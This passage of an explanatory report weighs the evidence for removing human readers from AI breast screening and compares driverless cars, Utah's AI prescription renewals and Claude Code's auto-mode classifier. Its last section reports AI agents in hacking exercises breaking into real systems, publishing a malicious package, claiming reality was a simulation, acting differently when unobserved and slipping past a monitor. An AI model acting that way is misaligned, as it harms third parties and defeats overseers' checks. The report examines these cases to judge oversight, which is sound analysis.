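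- The lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity have to be acceptable, as well as the estimates themselves.
- Studies report the types of cancer found and the number of interval cancers.
- If software finds a substantially different mix of cancers from human readers, researchers have to follow women until they can count interval cancers or later outcomes.
- If people work with the software, tests on image collections with extra cancers are unlikely to be enough. The guidance suggests randomised studies instead.
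- Evidence from one make of mammography machine may lead to approval for that make only.

The MASAI trial meets several of these requirements, including counting interval cancers, but it took place in Sweden and used one AI product and one model of mammography machine.

The guidance also warns that software could have an "irrevocable impact" on the health service's capacity to read mammograms, so a programme has to establish that the software remains effective before moving readers to other work. This would preserve the trained readers needed for a return to double reading. The Commission's panel suggests that each reader should read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year, far more than the 750 each would read under the earlier example's option of keeping 80 readers.

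In the consultation on the 2021 evidence summary, one respondent proposed introducing software gradually, first to screen out examinations and then as a second reader. The committee replied that each use raises different problems and needs its own studies. Its more recent support for phased introductions is consistent with this, because a programme can expand one tested arrangement in phases without assuming that the results apply to the next arrangement.

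The committee also warned against using the same test images too often. A developer who tries many versions on one set and keeps the best will get an inflated result. A programme that uses a fixed test set to check updates should therefore keep those images away from the developer and limit the number of attempts.

Ministers' statements have sometimes gone further than the committee's position. *Breast Cancer* (Merron, 2026), a written answer by a British health minister in March, acknowledged that no formal assessment was complete, but described a preliminary check by software and one radiologist as having already replaced two radiologists. That arrangement is close to what the EDITH trial is testing, and it is not the national standard. The topics listed in the UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC June 2026 meeting* (2026) do not include software in breast screening.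 The committee has said it will update its position when published research materially changes the evidence.

The table compares the four positions.

| Body | Reading arrangement it accepts | Main condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Two readers, with software as an aid | Very low certainty about the evidence |
| Italian scientific societies | One or two readers, depending on the software's score | Clinics measure accuracy locally |
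| Schiaffino and colleagues, for the European Society of Breast Imaging | Software as an aid, and perhaps in place of part of one reader's work | Mandatory monitoring |
| UK National Screening Committee | Two readers, except in research | British evidence on the whole screening pathway |

### What device law allows

In both the United States and the European Union, the rules depend on the intended use a manufacturer declares. Under the American classification, software that finds and assesses suspicious areas on medical images informs a clinician's decision but does not replace the clinician's full review. A company that wanted clinics to use its software without a human reading the mammograms would need a new authorisation for that use, as the maker of the eye test IDx-DR did.

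European device law has no comparable sentence. It puts software that informs a diagnosis in a higher risk class the more harm a wrong decision could do, and an independent certification organisation, called a notified body, reviews the evidence. A notified body can approve software that reports alone, as ChestLink's certificate for normal chest X-rays shows. The researcher Kicky van Leeuwen counted 20 certified products for breast imaging, 16 of them for mammography, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A certificate allows a company to sell its product for the declared use, but it does not show that a programme can safely remove a reader. A clinic that used a certified reading aid to leave examinations unread by a human might take on some of the manufacturer's legal duties, because it would have changed the product's purpose.

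Once their products are on sale, European manufacturers must update their safety reports at least every two years for medium-risk products and every year for higher-risk ones, and they normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. The FDA can order further studies, but it does not require most makers of such software to keep measuring its accuracy in clinics. It can also approve a company's plan for updates in advance, so that each one doesn't need a new clearance.

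Incident reports rarely reveal missed cancers, because neither a woman with an interval cancer nor her doctor can tell whether the software was at fault. The screening programme holds the records that could show an excess of interval cancers, so it cannot leave monitoring to the manufacturer.

#### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, override their results and stop them. The people overseeing a system have to understand its limits and be aware of automation bias, but the experiments on radiologists suggest that awareness alone won't prevent that bias.

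Article 14 does not require a person to check every result. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for mammograms. A programme could therefore argue that control charts, audit samples and the power to stop the software amount to human oversight. That argument would be reasonable only if the monitoring could detect missed cancers, which small audits rarely can.

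The Act also requires users to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for breast screening, where interval cancers can take three years to appear.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, programmes that want stricter oversight or longer record-keeping have to write those requirements into their contracts.

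### Laws about who reads

Even with an approved product, a programme may need a change in the law before it can remove the human reader. In the United States, federal mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram and the report to name that physician. FDA authorisation would not by itself allow a clinic to report mammograms without a physician's interpretation.

Germany's screening rules require two doctors to read each examination. AuntMinnieEurope quotes Alexander Katalinic, who led the PRAIM study, as saying that the national guideline is more than 20 years old but does not forbid additional methods. Many German radiologists therefore use software alongside double reading, without extra payment, while work on amending the guideline continues. In Britain, mammogram readers need not be doctors and include specially trained radiographers.

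European radiation law makes a doctor or another qualified professional responsible for each medical X-ray, including the evaluation of the result. It is unclear whether a professional could meet that duty by supervising software without seeing the images. Data protection law also restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they significantly affect a person, and the rules are stricter for health data. A programme with examinations that no human reads might need each woman's explicit consent or a specific law. The British interim guidance lists compliance with these rules as something to settle before a pilot.

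### What experts conclude from the same trials

Katalinic thinks the evidence from PRAIM and MASAI justifies ending human double reading. He proposes that one person and the software read the examinations that the software labels normal. MASAI is good evidence for this proposal, at least for the product it tested. PRAIM provides less support because two people read every examination in that study.

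Christiane Kuhl, president-elect of the European Society of Breast Imaging, goes much further than the society's recommendations. She told AuntMinnieEurope that autonomous software "can and should be used to replace radiologists" in screening, with radiologists seeing only the positive findings. Her reasons are that cancers are rare, that reading hundreds of normal mammograms is exhausting, and that software never gets tired or bored and already outperforms radiologists as a second reader. But software that works well as a second reader can still be unsafe alone, as the eight cancers missed by software in Derby suggest. The article is sponsored by Hologic, which sells mammography machines and software.

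Others, including Milch and Lee in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (2025), want more data on outcomes first. Their commentary appeared in April 2025, nine months before MASAI published its interval cancer results. The case for waiting is now weaker for triage, but it is still strong for examinations that no human reads. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence needed to support autonomous replacement "has not been produced". The review covers literature only up to 2025, so it omits the Córdoba trial, but that trial has not yet reported interval cancers.

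The Royal College of Radiologists supports the EDITH trial without endorsing either side. In *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*, the college's president, Katharine Halliday, welcomed the investment but warned of "major risks" and called expert clinical oversight essential. The college's more recent warning that EDITH is no quick fix is about staffing. If programmes train fewer radiologists because they expect software to take over, and the trial then disappoints, they will lack both the radiologists they need and software that can replace them.

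### What women accept

Surveys show much more support for software working with a person than for software alone. In *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2021), Ongena, Yakar and colleagues surveyed 922 Dutch women aged 16 to 75 from a panel representative of the population, and 77.8 percent agreed that a person has to check the software's result. Using software as a second reader had the support of 37.6 percent, while 37.1 percent were neutral. Support was lower for letting software select which mammograms get a second reading, with 31.5 percent in favour and 41.7 percent against. The Italian societies recommend this kind of triage, but not replacement.

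*Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 518 patients at an American breast imaging centre. About 71 percent preferred AI as a second reader, and only 4.4 percent accepted it as the only reader.

These answers may not predict what women would do, because the questions were hypothetical and many of the Dutch women were too young to be invited for screening. In MASAI, only 0.16 percent of women opted out, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. EDITH will record how many women opt out and why, according to its ISRCTN registration, but it also keeps a human reader throughout. A better survey would give women the expected number of missed cancers, false alarms and days of waiting under each arrangement and ask them to choose.

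#### Who gets the blame for a miss

The Dutch women had no settled view of who is responsible for an error. On whether the developer was responsible, 44.6 percent were neutral, and 39.2 percent were neutral on whether the radiologist was. The review *Bridging Pixels and Practice* cites research in which some women held both accountable.

When a radiologist does take part, the software's result can affect the verdict in a lawsuit. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge imaginary lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

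| What the software did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who overrules a correct flag therefore runs a greater legal risk than one who never had software. In screening, this risk could push arbiters to recall every woman the software flags. At the London rates, that would cause about 25 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. A programme could reduce the pressure by telling courts and patients how often flags are wrong, and by protecting arbiters who follow its written rules.

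The experiment does not show whom people would blame if no radiologist had looked. From December 9, 2026, new European product liability rules will explicitly treat software as a product, so patients can claim against the manufacturer if a defect harms them. But no reader finds every cancer, so one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. A programme that leaves examinations without a human reader should decide in advance who compensates women who are harmed, and should not make them prove which part of the system failed.

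#### What acceptance can justify

Women's views are a good reason to prefer one arrangement over another when both are safe, and they should help determine how many extra missed cancers are tolerable. But they can't replace data on interval cancers. Women have no way of knowing how many cancers the software misses, so neither their trust nor their distrust shows whether it is worse than a human reader.

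Distrust can still do harm if it keeps women away from screening. The UK National Screening Committee estimates that British breast screening prevents 1,300 deaths a year. If one in 20 of the women who now attend stopped coming, and they benefited as much as the others, screening would prevent about 65 fewer deaths a year. A programme that changes who reads the mammograms should therefore monitor attendance as closely as recalls.

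It could also let women ask for a human reader. This would respect their wishes but could use up most of the saving. If half of examinations could go without a human reader and 78 percent of the women concerned asked for one, only 11 percent of all examinations would go without.

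## Retiring human checks on other AI systems

Other organisations have begun to remove the people who check a machine's decisions. Waymo runs taxis without drivers. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks on a computer, increasingly act without first asking their users. In each case somebody had to decide how much evidence was enough, usually with less data than a screening programme has.

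### Driverless cars

While a company tests a self-driving car, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong. Removing that driver resembles going from one human reader to none, although a Waymo car can still send a request for information to a person elsewhere when its software has trouble interpreting a situation.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as people. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance a fleet would have to cover without a single death is

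3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover this distance, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before the cars go into service.

Waymo's early evidence was mostly indirect. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that drivers report to the police in its first million miles without a driver, and cited collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo says that in one reconstruction, which simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

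Two collisions in a million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per million. American drivers average about 3.3, so this record could not show that the cars were as safe as people. The reconstructions have the same strengths and weaknesses as studies on archived mammograms. They test rare and serious cases without risk to anyone, but researchers must assume how the other driver would have reacted.

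The evidence is much stronger now. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost the distance in the 2016 estimate. The counts in the table follow from the differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
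| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

With only three serious crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 99 percent fewer serious crashes. Even an 85 percent reduction is far larger than the 10 or 20 percent differences that screening researchers argue about, and bias alone would have to be enormous to produce it. Waymo's cars are newer than average, which could bias the comparison, but an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, found 90 percent fewer injury claims than for recent car models, close to the 92 percent for all cars. Outsiders can also repeat Waymo's main calculation because Waymo publishes its mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

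These data are still not enough to answer the question about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also notes that the 275-million-mile calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, but Waymo pools data from all its software versions. An earlier edition of Waymo's data covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, Waymo would have to run one version unchanged for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

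Serious crashes are a more practical measure. Human drivers have 0.21 per million miles, so a new version could be shown to match them with 14 million miles without one, which the fleet covers in about four weeks. The baseline has to be local, because human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

#### Faults without crashes

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars had driven too few miles on freeways, yet they carried passengers there. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and that a car on another freeway had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The construction-zone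 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo issued recalls for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled by hand. A person who misreads a road closure endangers only the people nearby, but every car in Waymo's fleet had the same weakness. Having one product read mammograms for a whole country carries the same kind of risk.

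In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, but the correction seems to have failed. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the federal road safety agency began examining the correction in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo had reported no collisions in these cases, so its excellent crash record could not have revealed the problem. A company that removes safety drivers needs to count violations as well as crashes, just as a screening programme needs to look at which cancers it misses as well as how many.

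California partially reversed its permission for Waymo, banning its cars from freeways but letting them drive elsewhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped its freeway rides in other states, and had already had to halt them in California once earlier that year. But the ban came after repeated incidents and failed corrections. A limit fixed in advance, such as a second entry into a construction zone after a correction, might have stopped the cars sooner.

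### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah approved a 12-month pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including some for high blood pressure and diabetes, but no controlled substances. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change the treatment. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not allow such renewals by software, but that Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

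The main performance figure at the start of the pilot came from Doctronic, which said its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Choosing a treatment is a different task from deciding whether a patient can safely stay on one, so the pilot needed its own evidence.

Utah planned to withdraw the doctors in steps. Healthesystems describes a first phase in which doctors review 250 patients' renewals before these reach a pharmacy, and a second in which doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) says the 250 applies to each drug class, whereas *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, says it means the first 250 patients in total.

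#### What 250 reviews can show

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2 percent, or 1,200 wrong renewals a year in a service that handles 100,000. The figure does not measure how serious the errors would be.

The discrepancy between the accounts matters a great deal. If doctors review 250 renewals in each drug class, the 1.2 percent limit applies to each class separately. If they review 250 in total, that averages 1.3 per drug across 190 drugs, and common drugs will take up most of the reviews, so a wrong rule for a rarely used drug might never come up. Another 1,000 reviews without an error would lower the overall limit to 0.24 percent, but in that phase patients may already be taking the drugs by the time a doctor discovers a mistake.

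A second company, Legion, has a pilot with written pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will let monthly random samples replace full review only after doctors have agreed with more than 98 percent of the software's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The first stage allows up to four disagreements and the second up to nine, which are compatible with true disagreement rates of up to 3.6 percent and 1.6 percent respectively. Software whose decisions doctors would reject 3 percent of the time would pass the first stage about one time in eight but would almost certainly fail the second.

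These pass marks are clearer than anything most screening programmes have published, but they measure agreement with doctors, not whether the patient should have had the drug. Automation bias could raise agreement if the doctor sees the software's decision first. The doctor and the software may also both rely on what the patient reports, in which case both will miss any symptom the patient leaves out. Utah could improve the test at little cost by having doctors decide before they see the software's answer, and by checking later whether patients had side effects or were admitted to hospital.

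#### Safety with the doctor still there

After about three months, the Utah office's update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Analyses supplied by Doctronic found no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk in the cases where its software and doctors had disagreed. But a medical practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, so the record cannot show what happens without that person. The MASAI trial has the same limitation, since a radiologist read every examination.

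In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot and described the software as "operating safely at the standard of care". Because a doctor authorised each renewal in the first phase, the state had good reason to think patients were safe during that phase, but it had little evidence about later phases.

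The best argument for the pilot is that some patients have trouble getting a renewal, especially in rural areas with few doctors. For a person who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, software that makes an occasional mistake could be an improvement, as the automated eye test was for Americans who had no eye examination. Utah did not yet have robust evidence of such benefits when it published its update. To get it, the state would need to know how many patients would have gone without their medicine, and how often doctors make mistakes when they renew the same drugs.

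Other companies went ahead without those answers. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI in addition to Doctronic's, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

### People who approve what AI agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode a separate automatic check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

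Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 percent of the requests but rejected 39 percent of whole plans. Many had already given up on individual approvals, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. As with mammograms, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore tested how users respond to a dangerous command.

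#### A paired test of the human check

An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the firm replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
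| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. If a person had also checked everything that auto mode allowed, the share blocked would have risen only to 89.6 percent. A screening programme should have this kind of count before it removes a reader, but few have one.

The human check added so little partly because people often missed the same commands as the classifier. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Their catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Readers of low-risk mammograms face a similar problem because they see hundreds of normal examinations for each one with cancer.

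Careful users would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose from a bad command than an engineer with a company's database open. The results also don't include false alarm rates for either the testers or auto mode. But careful users would have to be several times better than the testers to match auto mode, and the experiment is strong evidence against relying on users to approve commands one after another as a safeguard.

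Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, as German radiologists chose their viewer in PRAIM, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude sessions that the system did not flag.

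#### How often automatic approval fails

The published miss rates for auto mode vary with the test:

| What the classifier had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, first version | 17% |
| Dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks, before the classifier was improved | 12% |
| Artificial attacks, afterwards | 7% |

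The first figure comes from an article by Resilient Cyber, which also gives a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on real traffic. None of these percentages is the miss rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions ordinary use contains. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught, much as an updated mammography program can miss cancers that the old version found.

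In another test, a third party hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4 percent. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repeats add little information, the upper limit is closer to 4 percent.

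Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A clean record against past attacks is much weaker evidence of future performance than a clean record on past mammograms, because attackers, unlike tumours, look for whatever a classifier lets through.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which resembles triage in screening. This makes sense if the user gets only a few requests that deserve attention. If those requests arrive among hundreds of trivial ones, the experiment suggests that the user will approve nearly all of them.

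#### Break-ins that a success rate would not show

Companies often judge an agent by the share of tasks it completes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how much that figure can leave out. Four Anthropic models had been doing hacking exercises in which they had to find hidden text on a target computer. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them, and in seven runs they broke into real organisations' systems.

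In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. A success rate would show only whether the model found the hidden text, not whose computers it had entered on the way. An agent willing to break into other people's systems to finish its task may even score higher.

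Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. The fourth, from January, was not discovered until August because the first search had missed some of the records. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

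That search would be impossible in mammography, where rereading an image can't reveal a tumour that doesn't show on it. Agents leave a detailed record of their actions, and software can search all of it. But Anthropic relied on another copy of Claude for part of the search, and an automatic check can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. When the company tested new monitors on the records, one type missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic examined in depth.

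People can be misled in the same way. Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. It had varied the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and found that clearer signs that the model was on the real internet made little difference to its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

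### Six differences from breast screening

The table compares the cases on six points that determine what kind of evidence an organisation can collect.

| | Breast screening | Driverless cars | Prescription renewals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer become known? | Usually, from a biopsy or a cancer registry | For crashes, yes; for violations, only if someone notices | Often not, so a doctor's opinion stands in for it | Often, if someone searches the records |
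| How soon? | Up to three years | At once for a crash, after years for death rates | Days to months, if anyone follows the patient | Seconds to months |
| Does the system stay the same? | For a year or more, apart from machine upgrades | No, new software goes to the whole fleet | Depends on the company's updates | No, new models arrive within months |
| Are its errors independent of the checker's? | Partly | Largely, since software doesn't get drunk or tired | Only partly, if both rely on the patient's account | Poorly, in the tests so far |
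| Can it behave differently when tested? | No | Not on purpose, but test roads may be easier | No published sign of it | Yes |
| How large can one error be? | One woman, or everyone screened during a fault | One crash, or a fault in every car | One patient, or everyone on a drug | From a lost file to thousands of machines |

Driverless cars do best on most of these points. Crashes are public, police reports give a human baseline, and a fleet can collect data on serious injuries within weeks. The evidence for removing the driver on city streets is therefore better than the evidence for leaving mammograms unread by a human. Cars have one disadvantage, because only one driver can steer at a time. When a safety driver takes over, no one can see what the software would have done next, much as no one can see whether a woman's cancer would have become apparent between screenings once she has been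 recalled.

Prescription renewals may be the hardest of the three to evaluate, though they look simple. A patient who feels unwell after a wrong renewal may blame the illness, and no registry links the symptoms to the renewal. The absence of reported incidents in Utah is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar record would be for cars.

### Which lessons carry over

Removing people in steps makes sense in all three cases, as does requiring new evidence for each step. Waymo's record on city streets did not show how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes. Anthropic's data on auto mode cover only Claude Code, yet in October 2026 the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. An agent that sends emails or fills in forms can do different damage from one that writes code, so each use needs its own data.

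Paired running also works well for other AI systems, except cars. Doctors and software can judge the same renewals, and people and a classifier can judge the same commands, before either decision takes effect. The person should decide before seeing the machine's output. For cars, the nearest equivalents are simulation and comparisons with human drivers on the same roads.

The most widely useful lesson is to measure what the person adds. Software developers had always treated agents' approval requests as a safeguard, but one experiment showed that typical users caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Utah could run the same kind of test by adding a few renewals with known errors to the doctors' ordinary work. If the doctors caught nearly all of the errors, the state would have a good reason to keep them, while a low catch rate would show that the first phase offers less protection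 than the board and the patients suppose.

Rules for reversal also apply here, but they depend on a safe fallback. A taxi company can keep its cars off a freeway the same day, and a doctor can renew a prescription. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. It is sensible to give a person the decision when something may be wrong, but after approving 50 requests, testers blocked only about 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Stopping the task until someone has reviewed the whole plan would be a better fallback, since users reject plans far more readily than single commands.

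### Where they fail

Screening programmes can wait for interval cancers because the software changes slowly enough for the result to remain useful. AI agents change too quickly for this. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by September Anthropic was testing Opus 5. When Anthropic published its comparison of auto mode with a rival product in August, it added that OpenAI had released a new version of that product the week before. A three-year study would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

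Agents produce data faster than screening does, which partly makes up for this. A company can run a new model on the same tasks as the old one and search all the records within days. It can also give each new model fewer permissions until it has a record in real use. But the rarest failures may still take longer to appear than the model stays in service, as deaths do with Waymo's software versions. The company then has to argue from the record of earlier models that the new one is no worse, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong when the new model is much more capable than those before it.

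Tests on stored cases also work less well for agents. Recent language models show signs of recognising tests, whereas a mammography program gives an image the same score whether or not anyone is evaluating it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. They might therefore take harmful actions less often in the real world, or they might state that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about what the result means outside the test.

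Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An organisation therefore can't rely on good behaviour in a test, or on a model's own explanation, as it would rely on results from a fixed set of mammograms. Records from ordinary work are stronger evidence, provided that people or other software check them for harm as well as for completed tasks.

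Finally, a margin such as 20 percent more missed cancers relies on the errors being roughly equal in severity. Each missed cancer can be fatal, but it harms one woman, so a programme can weigh four more of them against shorter waits for everyone. Agents' errors vary too much in severity for such a margin. In one of Anthropic's own long sessions, auto mode blocked an agent's command to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete work in progress on hundreds of specialised chips. Had auto mode let the command through, it would have counted as one miss, the same as letting an agent overwrite a scratch file.

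An error rate alone is not enough to justify removing the person who approves an agent's actions. The organisation also has to limit the damage any single action can do, for example by keeping backups out of the agent's reach or giving it no access to live systems. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, and the user has to leave auto mode to run them. With such limits, a miss rate of 7 or 11 percent may be tolerable for reversible work, but it would be far too high for an agent that could erase a hospital's records.
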